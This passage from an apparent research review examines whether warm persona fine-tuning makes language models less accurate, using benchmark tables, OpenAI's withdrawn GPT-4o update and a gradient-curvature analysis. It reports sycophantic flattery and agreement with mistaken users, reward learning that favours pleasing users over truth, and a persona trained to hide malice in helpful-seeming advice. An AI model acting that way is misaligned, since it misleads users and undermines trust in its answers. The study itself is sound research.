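| Oxford warmth | 62.0 | 80.9 | 73.2 | 69.2 | 57.9 | 42.6 |
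| Accuracy first | 73.0 | 85.3 | 76.6 | 68.0 | 79.9 | 58.6 |

Under the Oxford instructions, Llama lost 16 points on TruthfulQA and 12 on MedQA, far more than chance would produce. These losses were larger than those from any of its ShareGPT training, and they are evidence against the claim that warmth is harmless. Llama's TriviaQA score rose slightly under the same prompt, so lost knowledge alone doesn't explain the drops. GPT-4o-mini showed nearly the reverse pattern, losing 11 points on TriviaQA and little on the other two benchmarks. Ibrahim and colleagues had also found that the effect of a warm prompt varied by model.

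Llama's large losses occurred only with the extreme and Oxford prompts, which, unlike the minimal and moderate prompts, contain no instruction to answer accurately. The missing instruction may therefore have caused some of the losses. Llama's 57.9% on TruthfulQA is also not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and a model that discussed both options without clearly choosing one might score equally badly.

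The "accuracy first" prompt allowed warmth but prohibited hedging a correct answer or agreeing with a wrong claim. Compared with the minimal prompt, it raised Llama's accuracy on all three benchmarks and its empathy score on CounselBench from 3.47 to 3.78. The Oxford instructions produced a much higher empathy score of 4.67. Llama therefore became somewhat warmer without losing accuracy, but its empathy score under this prompt stayed far below the level that accompanied the large accuracy losses.

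### Emotional and mistaken users

The largest errors in the Oxford study occurred when users were sad or mistaken. Shi and colleagues built a benchmark called EMOFACT to test the effect of emotional messages. They added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each of 1,664 items from ten of their benchmarks, which gave 13,312 emotional versions. The sentences range from "I'm so frustrated right now" to news of a mother's serious illness.

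Warm training did not make these models consistently more sensitive to emotion. On TriviaQA, the emotional sentences lowered Llama's accuracy by 4 points before warm training and 5 points after it, and DeepSeek's by 4 points before and 1 point after. In the Oxford study, by contrast, the warm Llama-8b lost almost no accuracy on plain questions but lost 13 points with sad users.

The two results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the warm models in EMOFACT were not trained on ShareGPT. Their training data came from sources chosen to match the benchmarks, including several of the benchmarks' own training sets. The answer format may also have reduced their errors, since a bare answer leaves little room for a sympathetic opening.

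EMOFACT also found effects in models with no persona training. The original Llama's accuracy on a set of medical reasoning questions fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed the user to crisis support instead of answering. Almost all of the loss came from sentences placed after the question, which reduced accuracy to 17%, compared with 42% when they came before it.

Its MASK score had the opposite pattern, rising from 36% to 60% with the emotional sentence at the end and barely changing with it at the start. Shi and colleagues suggest that emotional messages make models more careful and honest. Distraction would explain both results more simply. Many of the MASK prompts ask for something false, such as an article claiming that the moon landing was a hoax. A model that responds to the user's despair and ignores the request will fail a medical question, but it will also avoid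 writing the false article. Neither result would then be strong evidence of what the model believes or how honest it is.

EMOFACT does not cover users who state false beliefs about facts. In the separate sycophancy benchmark, users express opinions on questions about politics, philosophy and AI research, most of which have no agreed answer. The original models already sided with the user about 94% to 96% of the time, which left little room for warmth to make them more agreeable. The warm and no-tone models differed by less than 1 point on this test, but that is almost no evidence about whether a warm model will agree with a user who says the Earth is flat.

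So no one has compared warm and no-tone models on the sad and mistaken users for whom the Oxford errors were worst. For those users, premise 2 depends on the cold control, and the evidence from Qwen-32b is strong. On plain questions, the no-tone results show that fine-tuning a small model on the conversations alone can reduce its accuracy as much as fine-tuning it on a warm version of them.

This affects how researchers should test for gradient conflict, because the gradient from a set of warm replies includes whatever the model would have learned from the same conversations in their original tone. If the gradient from the warm replies opposes the factual gradient, the gradient from the original replies may oppose it just as strongly, and the conflict would then have little to do with the persona.

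## Other traits and other ways of training a persona

The warm models described so far were all trained with SFT on example responses. Premise 1 covers persona fine-tuning in general, so if it is true, errors should also rise when developers train other traits or use preference optimization or RL. Researchers have tried several of these combinations, but they have mostly tested the models on standard benchmarks, not with the sad and mistaken users who brought out the worst errors in the Oxford study.

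### Agreeableness and other traits

Psychologists often describe personality using the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Agreeable people tend to cooperate and avoid conflict, so agreeableness is the closest of the five to warmth. In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama-3-70B to show one trait at a time, at a high or low level.

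Li and colleagues began with 846,304 Facebook posts and the personality scores of the people who wrote them. They trained smaller models to write like people who score high or low on a trait, and used these to steer a larger model as it wrote 100,000 replies to lines of everyday dialogue. In one scene, Sharif asks a friend he has just helped whether they feel better. The highly agreeable reply calls him an amazing friend, while the disagreeable one begins, "Save it, Sharif." They then fine-tuned Llama-3-70B on the replies with SFT or DPO. For DPO, they used the reply at the opposite level of the trait as the rejected one.

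After SFT, the highly agreeable model averaged 60.4% across five areas of reasoning, compared with 57.2% for the disagreeable model and 54.5% for the original. The highly conscientious model averaged 60.9%, compared with 56.9% for the model low in conscientiousness. At face value, these results contradict premise 1 for both traits.

However, 5 of the 5.9 points that the agreeable model gained over the original come from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense. The original scored 27% on it and the agreeable model 77%. Since the original scored 74.5% on MMLU, its low CommonsenseQA score was probably due to not answering in the expected form, rather than a lack of common sense, and the training probably fixed that.

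The table shows percentage accuracy for high agreeableness on four of the tests. The trained models also received a prompt naming the trait, so the last two columns combine the effects of prompting and training.

| Test | Original | Prompt only | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 58.6 | 52.3 | 54.4 | 59.6 |
| MMLU | 74.5 | 69.0 | 72.8 | 34.3 |
| GSM8K | 80.6 | 87.2 | 87.0 | 87.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 27.0 | 45.0 | 77.0 | 21.3 |

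DPO cut the MMLU score by more than half, to within 10 points of guessing. But the model improved at grade-school mathematics and its TruthfulQA score held steady, so it is unlikely to have lost half its knowledge. It may have become bad at picking a lettered option. DPO for low agreeableness left the MMLU score at 62.5%, so the direction of the trait also seems to matter, although Li and colleagues did not investigate why.

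TruthfulQA is the test closest to factual reliability, and all ten SFT models scored 1.9 to 7.8 points below the original on it. The model trained for high agreeableness lost 4.2 points, and the one trained for low agreeableness lost 7.0. If agreeableness made the model less truthful, the disagreeable model should have scored higher than the agreeable one. All ten models shared training on short social dialogue and a prompt telling them to be a certain kind of person, and either could have caused the losses. Without a model trained on neutral replies to the same dialogue, these results give some support to premise 1 and almost none to premise 2.

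The prompts alone had large effects. When a prompt told the model without persona training that it was a person with high neuroticism, its GSM8K score fell from 81% to 26%. A prompt for low conscientiousness lowered the score to 33%. The model was presumably role-playing an anxious or careless person who gets sums wrong, which limits how well these experiments apply to assistants that change their manner but are still meant to answer correctly.

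Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, also used prompts to look for a direct link between agreeableness and sycophancy. They wrote descriptions of 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and had 13 small open models play each one. Each model first rated how well 40 statements from a personality questionnaire described the character, which gave the character an agreeableness score. It then responded, in character, to 4,950 messages in which a user states an opinion and invites agreement. A program used key words and phrases to score each response as 1 for agreeing, 0.5 for partly agreeing and 0 for disagreeing.

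In nine of the 13 models, the more agreeable characters agreed with users more often, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.87. GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model, showed the reverse, with a correlation of −0.48. The smallest model agreed with everything, whichever character it played.

In the same nine models, though, the average character was less sycophantic than the plain assistant. Llama 3.1 8B's sycophancy score was 0.36 with no character and averaged 0.05 with one, and at least 273 of its 275 characters scored below the plain assistant. Shah and colleagues suggest that an explicit persona gives the model an anchor. A character with a job and a temperament may have views that give it grounds to disagree, while a generic assistant has little to go on besides the user's opinion.

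Whether agreeableness increases sycophancy therefore depends on the comparison. Models playing agreeable characters were more sycophantic than those playing disagreeable ones, but mostly less sycophantic than models given no character. The questions were matters of opinion, so the study does not show whether the agreeable characters got more facts wrong. It does show that these models associated an agreeable manner with agreement before being fine-tuned for it, as we would expect from learned deference.

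### Character training

AI companies shape their assistants' default personality through what they call character training, but they have published few details. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built an open version and used it to give 11 personas to each of three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B). The replies about steroids that Lambert reproduces came from this project.

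The method has three stages:

1. The researchers write a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements describing the persona. The humorous one includes "I am not afraid to gently tease".
2. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of prompts while following the constitution. The model in training answers the same prompts without it. DPO then trains the model to prefer the larger model's answers to its own.
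3. The trained model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. SFT on these 12,000 texts strengthens the persona.

Maiya and colleagues benchmarked three of the personas. The "loving" assistant validates feelings and offers kind, hopeful support. The "flourishing" assistant is candid, tells hard truths and puts the good of humanity first. The "misalignment" assistant hides malice in advice that seems helpful. The table shows percentage accuracy on the two most relevant tests.

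| Model and test | Original | Loving | Flourishing | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 45.9 | 45.4 | 42.9 | 34.1 |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 54.7 | 47.4 | 47.9 | 35.6 |
| Gemma, TruthfulQA | 43.9 | 46.6 | 44.5 | 35.8 |
| Llama, MMLU | 67.4 | 65.3 | 64.1 | 53.9 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 74.1 | 74.4 | 74.2 | 73.5 |
| Gemma, MMLU | 60.6 | 59.2 | 59.5 | 56.8 |

Maiya and colleagues conclude that only the misalignment persona notably reduced capability. This holds for Llama and Gemma, whose loving versions stayed within 3 points of the originals on both tests, but not for Qwen, which lost about 7 points on TruthfulQA with both the loving and the flourishing personas. With standard errors of 1.2 points on each score, a loss that large would very rarely occur by chance.

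Warmth is a poor explanation for Qwen's loss, because the candid persona, which tells hard truths, lost almost exactly as much as the loving one, which validates feelings. In Llama, the candid persona did slightly worse than the loving one. As with the Big Five models, these results suggest that the cause is something the personas' training had in common. So premise 1 holds for one of the three models on this test, but comparing the personas gives evidence against premise 2.

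The misalignment persona is a useful check on the benchmarks. Under its constitution, the model should give plausible information that may mislead, and its training data contained many subtly wrong answers. All three models lost 8 to 19 points on TruthfulQA, but Qwen's score on MMLU, one of the most widely used tests of knowledge, fell by only 0.6 points. The researchers scored these benchmarks by comparing the probabilities that the model gave to the listed answers, so the model never had to write a reply, which is where a persona can do much of its harm.

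None of the benchmark questions came from a user who expressed feelings or a mistaken belief. One of the 11 personas was an assistant that always agrees and excuses the user's mistakes, but Maiya and colleagues did not report its benchmark scores.

### Rewarding empathy

In RL, the model learns from its own replies, which may keep it closer to its starting point and so reduce forgetting. But it may also learn to agree with users if agreeing gets higher scores.

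In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for making simulated users feel better. DeepSeek-V3 played each user, who had a personality, a backstory, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply, DeepSeek-V3 reasoned about how the user would feel and updated an emotion score between 0 and 100. Each conversation lasted at most ten turns, and the reward was the final score divided by 100. They trained the model on 500 such scenarios with two common RL algorithms, PPO and GRPO, each with and without a step in which the model reasons privately before it replies.

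The table shows the model's average emotion score on a separate set of conversations and its results on tests of mathematics (MATH500), programming (LiveCodeBench) and instruction following (IFEval).

| Training | Emotion score | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 77.8 | 26.7 | 70.4 |
| PPO | 61.7 | 76.2 | 33.3 | 72.3 |
| PPO with reasoning | 79.2 | 76.6 | 28.0 | 68.6 |
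| GRPO | 68.3 | 77.4 | 30.0 | 72.1 |
| GRPO with reasoning | 72.0 | 75.2 | 29.3 | 69.7 |

The best run raised the emotion score from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 79.9 of a much larger GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing, so some of that gain may reflect skill at pleasing DeepSeek-V3 in particular. Programming scores rose. Mathematics scores fell in all four runs, but by at most 2.6 points, which is within the range of chance for a test of 500 problems.

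This is good evidence that a model can become much more supportive without losing its ability to do mathematics or write code. It provides little evidence about factual reliability, because the reward did not check whether what cheered the user up was true. Wang and colleagues also found that the models used much more praise and what they call deep empathy, which includes sharing a personal experience that supports the user's view. That is kind when the user's view is reasonable, but it would be sycophantic if the user believed the Earth was flat. The main results include no test of factual recall and none with users who state false beliefs.

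Shi and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on the same base model and did test recall. They used GRPO on 3,000 short messages from users describing emotional situations. A judge model scored each reply on whether it showed an understanding of the user, expressed warmth and met an unspoken need. A second part of the reward covered qualities such as clarity and accuracy, but the judge had no reference answers, so it could only reward a reply for seeming accurate.

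| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CounselBench (empathy, 1 to 5) | 3.59 | 3.92 |
| GSM8K | 87% | 87% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 45% | 49% |
| TruthfulQA | 77% | 77% |
| MedQA | 61% | 63% |
| TriviaQA | 35% | 29% |
| MASK | 26% | 20% |

Factual recall on TriviaQA and belief honesty on MASK both fell by about 6 points. The TriviaQA drop is at the edge of what chance could produce, and the MASK drop is well within that range. A change in wording could also have lowered the TriviaQA score. The experiment was one training run on one model, and Shi and colleagues call it preliminary.

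Still, the two experiments are more consistent with each other than their conclusions suggest. If Shi and colleagues had tested only mathematics and programming, they too would have reported that empathy training did no harm. The RLVER models could have lost as much factual recall as Shi and colleagues' models did, and the published scores would not have shown it.

In the Oxford study, the warm Qwen-32b kept its MMLU and GSM8K scores but became far less accurate with sad and mistaken users. Even a full set of stable benchmark scores would therefore leave open the more important question of whether RL or character training avoids this loss of accuracy. Answering it would require testing the trained models on factual questions written as if by such users. The RLVER models would be especially interesting to test, since they were trained in conversations with unhappy users and rewarded for cheering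 them up.

### Deployed assistants

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with a mix of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the button data probably made things worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In *Sycophancy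 in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, the company described the update as an attempt to improve the model's default personality and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

This account fits learned deference well, since users rewarded agreement and the model learned to agree. The episode is weaker evidence for premise 1, because OpenAI published no error rates and changed several things at once. It does show that RL doesn't automatically protect against sycophancy and that the usual checks can easily miss it. OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy test among its launch checks and went ahead with the release.

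OpenAI first changed the system prompt, on the Sunday night before the full withdrawal, to reduce much of the harm quickly. If the change worked as intended, much of the problem lay in how the model tended to respond rather than in lost knowledge, which a prompt cannot restore.

In August 2025, OpenAI deliberately made GPT-5 friendlier after users complained that it was too formal, and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. If that is right, a developer can add at least a little warmth without adding sycophancy. But OpenAI gave no figures and described the changes as subtle. The warmth training in the Oxford study was not subtle, so the two results are compatible.

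In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1, a successor to GPT-5 that was "warmer by default". OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) mentions significant improvements in mathematics and programming but gives no results for sycophancy or for accuracy with emotional users. It does include some pairs of replies from the two models, one of them to a user who has spilled coffee on themselves before a meeting and asks whether everyone thought they were an idiot. GPT-5's reply is that "most people probably didn't think that", while the warmer GPT-5.1's is "no, they didn't". Neither model had evidence of what the people at the meeting thought. OpenAI chose the example to illustrate tone, and a single pair of replies does not show how the models behave in general. But without "probably", the reply makes a slightly stronger claim, and a benchmark of trivia or mathematics questions would not detect that change.

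## What conflicting gradients mean near a trained optimum

Premise 3 is that persona gradients oppose factual gradients at or near the point where fine-tuning starts. Whether they can depends on how well the model has already learned to answer the questions. If its weights are exactly at a minimum of the factual loss, the factual gradient is zero, so the persona gradient cannot oppose it. Persona training can still raise the factual loss a lot from there, but gradient conflict at the start can't be the cause.

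### Slope and curvature

Let $F(\theta)$ be the factual loss, such as the average negative log-probability of the correct answers, and let $W(\theta)$ be the loss for imitating warm replies. If fine-tuning changes the weights by $d$, a second-order Taylor expansion gives the approximate change in $F$:

$$F(\theta + d) - F(\theta) \approx \nabla F(\theta)^\top d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H d$$

$H$ is the Hessian of $F$, the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. The first term is the effect of the slope at the starting point, and the second is the effect of curvature.

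A single gradient step on the warmth loss has $d = -\eta \nabla W$, so the change in $F$ becomes

$$-\eta\, \nabla F^\top \nabla W + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, \nabla W^\top H\, \nabla W$$

If the gradients conflict, the first-order term raises the factual loss in proportion to the step size, while the curvature term grows with the square of the step size. If the factual loss $F$ initially rises by $a$ per unit of distance and has curvature $\kappa$ along the path, moving a distance $s$ raises it by about $as + \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa s^2$. The slope contributes more than the curvature only when $s$ is below $2a/\kappa$.

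At an exact minimum, $a$ is zero and the loss rises by $\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa s^2$, so early damage depends only on how far the weights move and how sharply the loss curves in that direction. In *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020) used this argument to explain why networks forget one task when they learn another. The argument assumes that the model has finished learning the old task. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) uses the same approximation and checks this assumption by inspecting the training losses and the size of the gradient updates.

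Curvature damage is also symmetric, since replacing $d$ with $-d$ leaves $d^\top H d$ unchanged. From a minimum, a warm update and its exact reverse would do equal harm. In the Oxford study, warm training harmed Qwen-32b and cold training did not. This difference does not by itself establish a slope, because a cold update is not the reverse of a warm one. Both teach the model about the same conversations, and they could differ in how far they move the weights or in how sharply the loss curves along the way.

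Conflict that appears later in training is weaker evidence for the premise. When the steps are very small, $F$ changes at the rate $-\nabla F^\top \nabla W$. So if warmth training raises the factual loss, the two gradients must conflict at some point, whatever the cause. A negative inner product halfway through training may only confirm that the factual loss is rising. For premise 3 to explain anything, the gradients must already conflict at the starting point, and the slope there must be steep enough to account for much of the eventual damage.

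### A two-parameter example

Consider a model with only two weights, $x$ and $y$, and these losses:

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}(4x^2 + 0.1y^2), \qquad W = \tfrac{1}{2}(x + y - 2)^2$$

The factual loss has its minimum at the origin and curves 40 times as sharply along $x$ as along $y$. The warmth loss is zero wherever $x + y = 2$, so all models on that line are equally warm.

Training starts at the origin, where $\nabla F = (0, 0)$ and $\nabla W = (-2, -2)$. The gradients do not conflict there, and the cosine of the angle between them is undefined because $\nabla F$ has zero length. A gradient step on $W$ with $\eta = 0.05$ moves the weights to $(0.1, 0.1)$ and raises $F$ from 0 to 0.0205. The gradients are now $(0.4, 0.01)$ and $(-1.8, -1.8)$, which conflict, with a cosine of about −0.72. This conflict comes from the curvature of $F$ and appears only after the step has raised $F$.

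If training continues on $W$ alone, the weights move in a straight line to $(1, 1)$, where $F$ is 2.05. All points on the line $x + y = 2$ are equally warm, and factual loss on that line is lowest where $4x = 0.1y$, which gives $x = 2/41$ and $y = 80/41$.

| Point $(x, y)$ | Distance from start | Warmth loss | Factual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| After one step (0.1, 0.1) | 0.14 | 1.62 | 0.0205 |
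| End of training on $W$ (1, 1) | 1.41 | 0 | 2.05 |
| Cheapest warm point (0.05, 1.95) | 1.95 | 0 | 0.195 |

The least damaging warm point is farther from the start than $(1, 1)$ but has less than a tenth of the damage. Becoming warm therefore did not require most of the harm, which came from the path that training took. Gradient descent did not reach the less damaging point because $W$ depends only on the sum $x + y$, so its gradient moves both weights equally, including the one that affects the factual loss more.

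The angle between the gradients is a poor measure of how much persona fine-tuning harms factual reliability. Their cosine stays at −0.72 from the first step to the end of the path, while the factual loss grows a hundredfold.

The cosine between the gradients also depends on the units in which we measure the weights. If we use $u = 2x$ and $v = \sqrt{0.1}\,y$ instead, the factual loss becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}(u^2 + v^2)$, and gradient descent on the warmth loss goes straight to the warm point with the lowest factual loss. After the first step, the cosine along this path is exactly −1, so the gradients conflict more than on the original path, even though this path does less harm to factual reliability.

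The angle between two raw gradients may not describe the update that a model actually receives, because common training methods change the units. Adam rescales the step for each weight, and LoRA trains two thin matrices instead of the full weight matrix. Adam's steps also include momentum from earlier gradients. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) separates the effects of this history from those of the current gradient, and reports cases in which the curvature damage from the history outweighs a protective interaction between the history and the current gradient.

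### Where a real slope could come from

Real conflict can exist at the start of persona training, because a released model is unlikely to be at a minimum for every kind of factual question. Its developers trained it on a broad mixture of text and tasks, and correcting a sad user's false belief was at most a tiny part of that mixture. The loss on such replies could therefore have a steep slope even if the loss on the whole mixture had none.

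The cold control supports this, because cold training made Llama-70b more accurate in every condition. No small change could have done that if the original model had already been at a minimum of its error rate. Accuracy is not the same as loss, but the result suggests this model still had room to improve when persona training began.

In *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, Kwapong (2026) trained small image-recognition networks on one task and then another, and estimated how much of the early damage to the first task came from its leftover gradient and how much from curvature. Where a network had learned the first task well, with 97% to 99% average accuracy, the first task's gradient was only 4% to 7% as large as the second's and accounted for 25% to 35% of the damage. In a network that had reached only 78% accuracy, the first task's gradient was 94% as large as the second's and accounted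 for 57% of the damage. These figures are for settings in which forgetting was slow. When it was fast, the gradient's share was 10% to 12% for the well-learned tasks and 23% for the half-learned one.

If language models behave similarly, premise 3 is more plausible for correcting sad or mistaken users than for ordinary trivia. Each kind of user has a separate factual loss with its own slope and curvature. A steeper slope or sharper curvature for sad users could explain why warmth training reduced Qwen-32b's accuracy more with them than on plain questions, but the Oxford researchers measured neither.

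Earlier training can also leave a model balanced between two goals. Suppose a developer has already minimized a weighted sum of the factual and warmth losses, $\alpha F + \beta W$, with both weights positive. At the minimum, the gradient of the sum is zero:

$$\alpha \nabla F + \beta \nabla W = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \nabla F = -\frac{\beta}{\alpha} \nabla W$$

Unless both are zero, the warmth and factual gradients point in opposite directions. To first order, any change that lowers the warmth loss by a small amount raises the factual loss by $\beta/\alpha$ times that amount.

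In the two-parameter example with equal weights, the balance point is about $(0.04, 1.78)$. Both gradients have a length of 0.25 there, and their cosine is −1. Training on warmth alone from that point raises $F$ from 0.162 to 0.210, an increase of 0.048. Starting from the origin, where the gradients did not conflict at first, the increase is 2.05. The balanced model had much less warmth left to gain, but $F$ rose more per unit of improvement in warmth. We therefore cannot predict from the angle alone how far training will go or how much $F$ will rise.

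Released assistants could plausibly be near such a balance, since developers reward them both for correct answers and for replies that people like. But the argument applies only roughly, because training stops before an exact minimum and the loss on a new set of warm replies differs from the developer's earlier reward for pleasing users. With three or more goals, only the weighted sum of the gradients has to be zero, so the gradients for facts and warmth could align while both oppose the gradient for a third goal, such as brevity.

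Gradients oppose each other at a balance point for any two goals that earlier training has traded off, such as brevity and thoroughness, so the opposition is little evidence about warmth in particular. It shows that no small change to this model can improve one goal without worsening the other, though a different model might do better on both.

### Average and individual gradients

The gradient of the average factual loss can be zero even when the gradients for individual questions are not. Suppose the factual loss is the average of two questions' losses, $\tfrac{1}{2}(x-1)^2$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}(x+1)^2$. At $x = 0$ both losses are 0.5 and their gradients are −1 and 1, which cancel. If a warmth step moves $x$ to 0.1, the first loss falls to 0.405 and the second rises to 0.605, so the average rises by only 0.005. The warmth gradient agrees with the first question's gradient and conflicts with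 the second's, but it does not conflict with the average gradient, which is zero.

At a minimum of the average loss, the inner products between the warmth gradient and the individual questions' gradients average to zero, so if some are positive, others must be negative. Researchers who count how many questions or small batches conflict with a persona gradient will therefore find conflicts even where premise 3 is false. To test the premise, they need to average the inner products over enough questions to distinguish a real slope from sampling noise. The choice of questions also matters, because an average over trivia could hide a consistent conflict on messages from mistaken users.

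Individual gradients are still useful because they contain information about curvature. The Fisher information matrix is the average of $gg^\top$, where $g$ is the gradient for one example, so for any update $d$:

$$d^\top\, \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]\, d = \mathbb{E}\big[(g^\top d)^2\big]$$

When a model fits its data well, this matrix is close to the Hessian, so large individual gradients that cancel on average indicate high curvature. In the two-question example, the average squared gradient and the curvature are both 1. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) warns that the match can fail away from a minimum. Individual gradients are therefore least reliable as a measure of curvature when the average gradient is not close to zero.

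### Why unrelated training can do damage

A language model has billions of weights, and its loss curves sharply in only a small fraction of directions. A random update would mostly lie outside those directions. If persona updates were effectively random with respect to factual knowledge, the damage from curvature should be small.

However, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, found that updates for a new task align with the sharp directions of an old one far more than chance would predict. In small networks, nearly 10% of the update, measured by squared length, lay in the sharpest 0.06% of directions. As a result, the update did roughly a thousand times as much damage to the old task as a random update of the same size. The alignment appeared even when the old task was classifying images and the new one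 was judging the sentiment of text.

Peng and colleagues trace this to the network's weight matrices, which come to act mainly in a few dimensions as the network learns the old task. The old task's sharp directions and the new task's gradients depend on those matrices, so both end up in the same small part of weight space. In these experiments, the curvature term tracked the early rise in the old task's loss, while the slope term captured little of the rise or predicted a decrease. So two tasks can interfere badly even if their goals aren't opposed and their gradients don't conflict at the start.

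### Sharpness in language models

Several groups have tested the curvature account on language models, but they trained the models on mathematics, code or general instructions rather than personas.

Longer pretraining can make a model more fragile. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, compared two versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, one trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. The longer-trained version was better before fine-tuning, but after instruction tuning it did up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on science questions. In much smaller models, random noise of a fixed size also did more damage the longer they had trained. The researchers did not see the effect in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens, so it may start later in larger models.

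If sharp curvature causes this fragility, flattening the loss should reduce forgetting. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This favors solutions where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly.

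Watts and colleagues pretrained models of 20 to 150 million parameters with SAM or the standard optimizer, AdamW, and then fine-tuned them on five datasets. They compared models that had learned the new data equally well. In one comparison of 60-million-parameter models fine-tuned on code, pretraining loss rose by 0.1 for the SAM model and 0.5 for the AdamW model. SAM reduced forgetting even when both models had the same pretraining loss before fine-tuning.

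They also took a version of OLMo-2-1B already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on another 50 billion with each optimizer. Before fine-tuning, the SAM model averaged 42.9 on a set of benchmarks, slightly below the other model's 43.2. It then forgot 31% less after fine-tuning on one mathematics dataset, 22% less on another and 35% less on general instructions. It showed no benefit after fine-tuning on music-related text.

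SAM also reduced the damage from 4-bit quantization by 40%. Quantization rounds weights to save memory and has no training objective, so it has no gradient that could conflict with the factual one. The loss of ability it causes is due to fragility alone. This shows that the size of an update and the sharpness of the loss can be enough to make a model worse, though it doesn't show that persona training works the same way.

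Varying the learning rate also tests how much the initial angle matters. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models on conversations at several learning rates. Among runs that had reached the same loss on the fine-tuning data, those with higher learning rates had lost more general ability. All runs of a given model began with the same weights and data, so the initial angle between the average gradients was the same and cannot explain why some runs forgot more than others.

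Curvature is a plausible reason, but distance may matter too. Two models can reach the same fine-tuning loss after moving different distances, as the two warm points in the example show. Either way, the result makes it more likely that a higher learning rate contributed to the losses Shi and colleagues found without a persona.

Rofin and colleagues also followed models through pretraining. Measuring the Hessian would have taken too much compute, so they added random noise to the weights and recorded how much the model's predictions changed. In SmolLM3-3B, this estimate of sharpness stayed flat while the pretraining learning rate was constant, then rose rapidly when the developers began to lower the rate. Forgetting after fine-tuning increased at the same point. The timing suggests that lowering the learning rate made the model sharper and more prone to forgetting, although Rofin and colleagues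 say they can't establish causation.

### Telling slope from curvature

The studies of sharpness show that curvature matters, but they don't rule out that the old loss also has a slope. A more direct test is to take a very small step on the new data and see whether the old loss rises. If the gradients really conflict, it rises immediately. If the harm comes only from curvature, a small step does almost no damage, or even helps, and the old loss rises only with larger steps.

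In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) computed an update from one dataset and searched for the smallest step size at which it raised the loss on another. This critical step size would be zero if the two datasets' gradients really conflicted at the start, so it can be used to test for conflict.

They applied the measure to OLMo-2 7B, using updates from mixtures of mathematics and ordinary pretraining text. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the critical step size for the pretraining loss was about a tenth of those for other tasks. It was still above zero, so a small enough step on that mixture must have lowered the pretraining loss slightly, while larger steps raised it. This fits damage caused by curvature rather than by gradients that conflicted at the start, at least for pretraining text on average.

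Kalra and colleagues then trained the model on a billion tokens with different mixtures and learning rates. GSM8K scores generally rose most with little pretraining text and a high learning rate, which took the model past the critical step size. MMLU scores held up best when training stayed below it. The best compromise used about 60% pretraining text, close to the 70% that the measure had suggested beforehand. A persona version of this experiment would use updates from warm replies and test the loss on correct answers to sad and mistaken users. It would need only a few loss evaluations for each update.

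*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* considers both the slope and the curvature of the loss. It penalizes changes to the dominant directions of each original weight matrix, using them as a proxy, which takes little compute, for the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. In the first attention layer, a block of about 5% of these directions contained about 20% of the Fisher measure of sensitivity, four times the share we would expect by chance. Most of the sensitivity is still unprotected.

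The researchers fine-tuned three models on mathematics with and without the penalty. They also tested dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which weights each token's gradient by the probability the model already gives it. The table shows average TruthfulQA scores.

| Model | Original | Ordinary SFT | With the penalty | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.5 | 56.3 | 57.8 | 60.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 62.4 | 61.4 | 66.6 |
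| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.0 | 50.6 | 52.3 | 57.9 |

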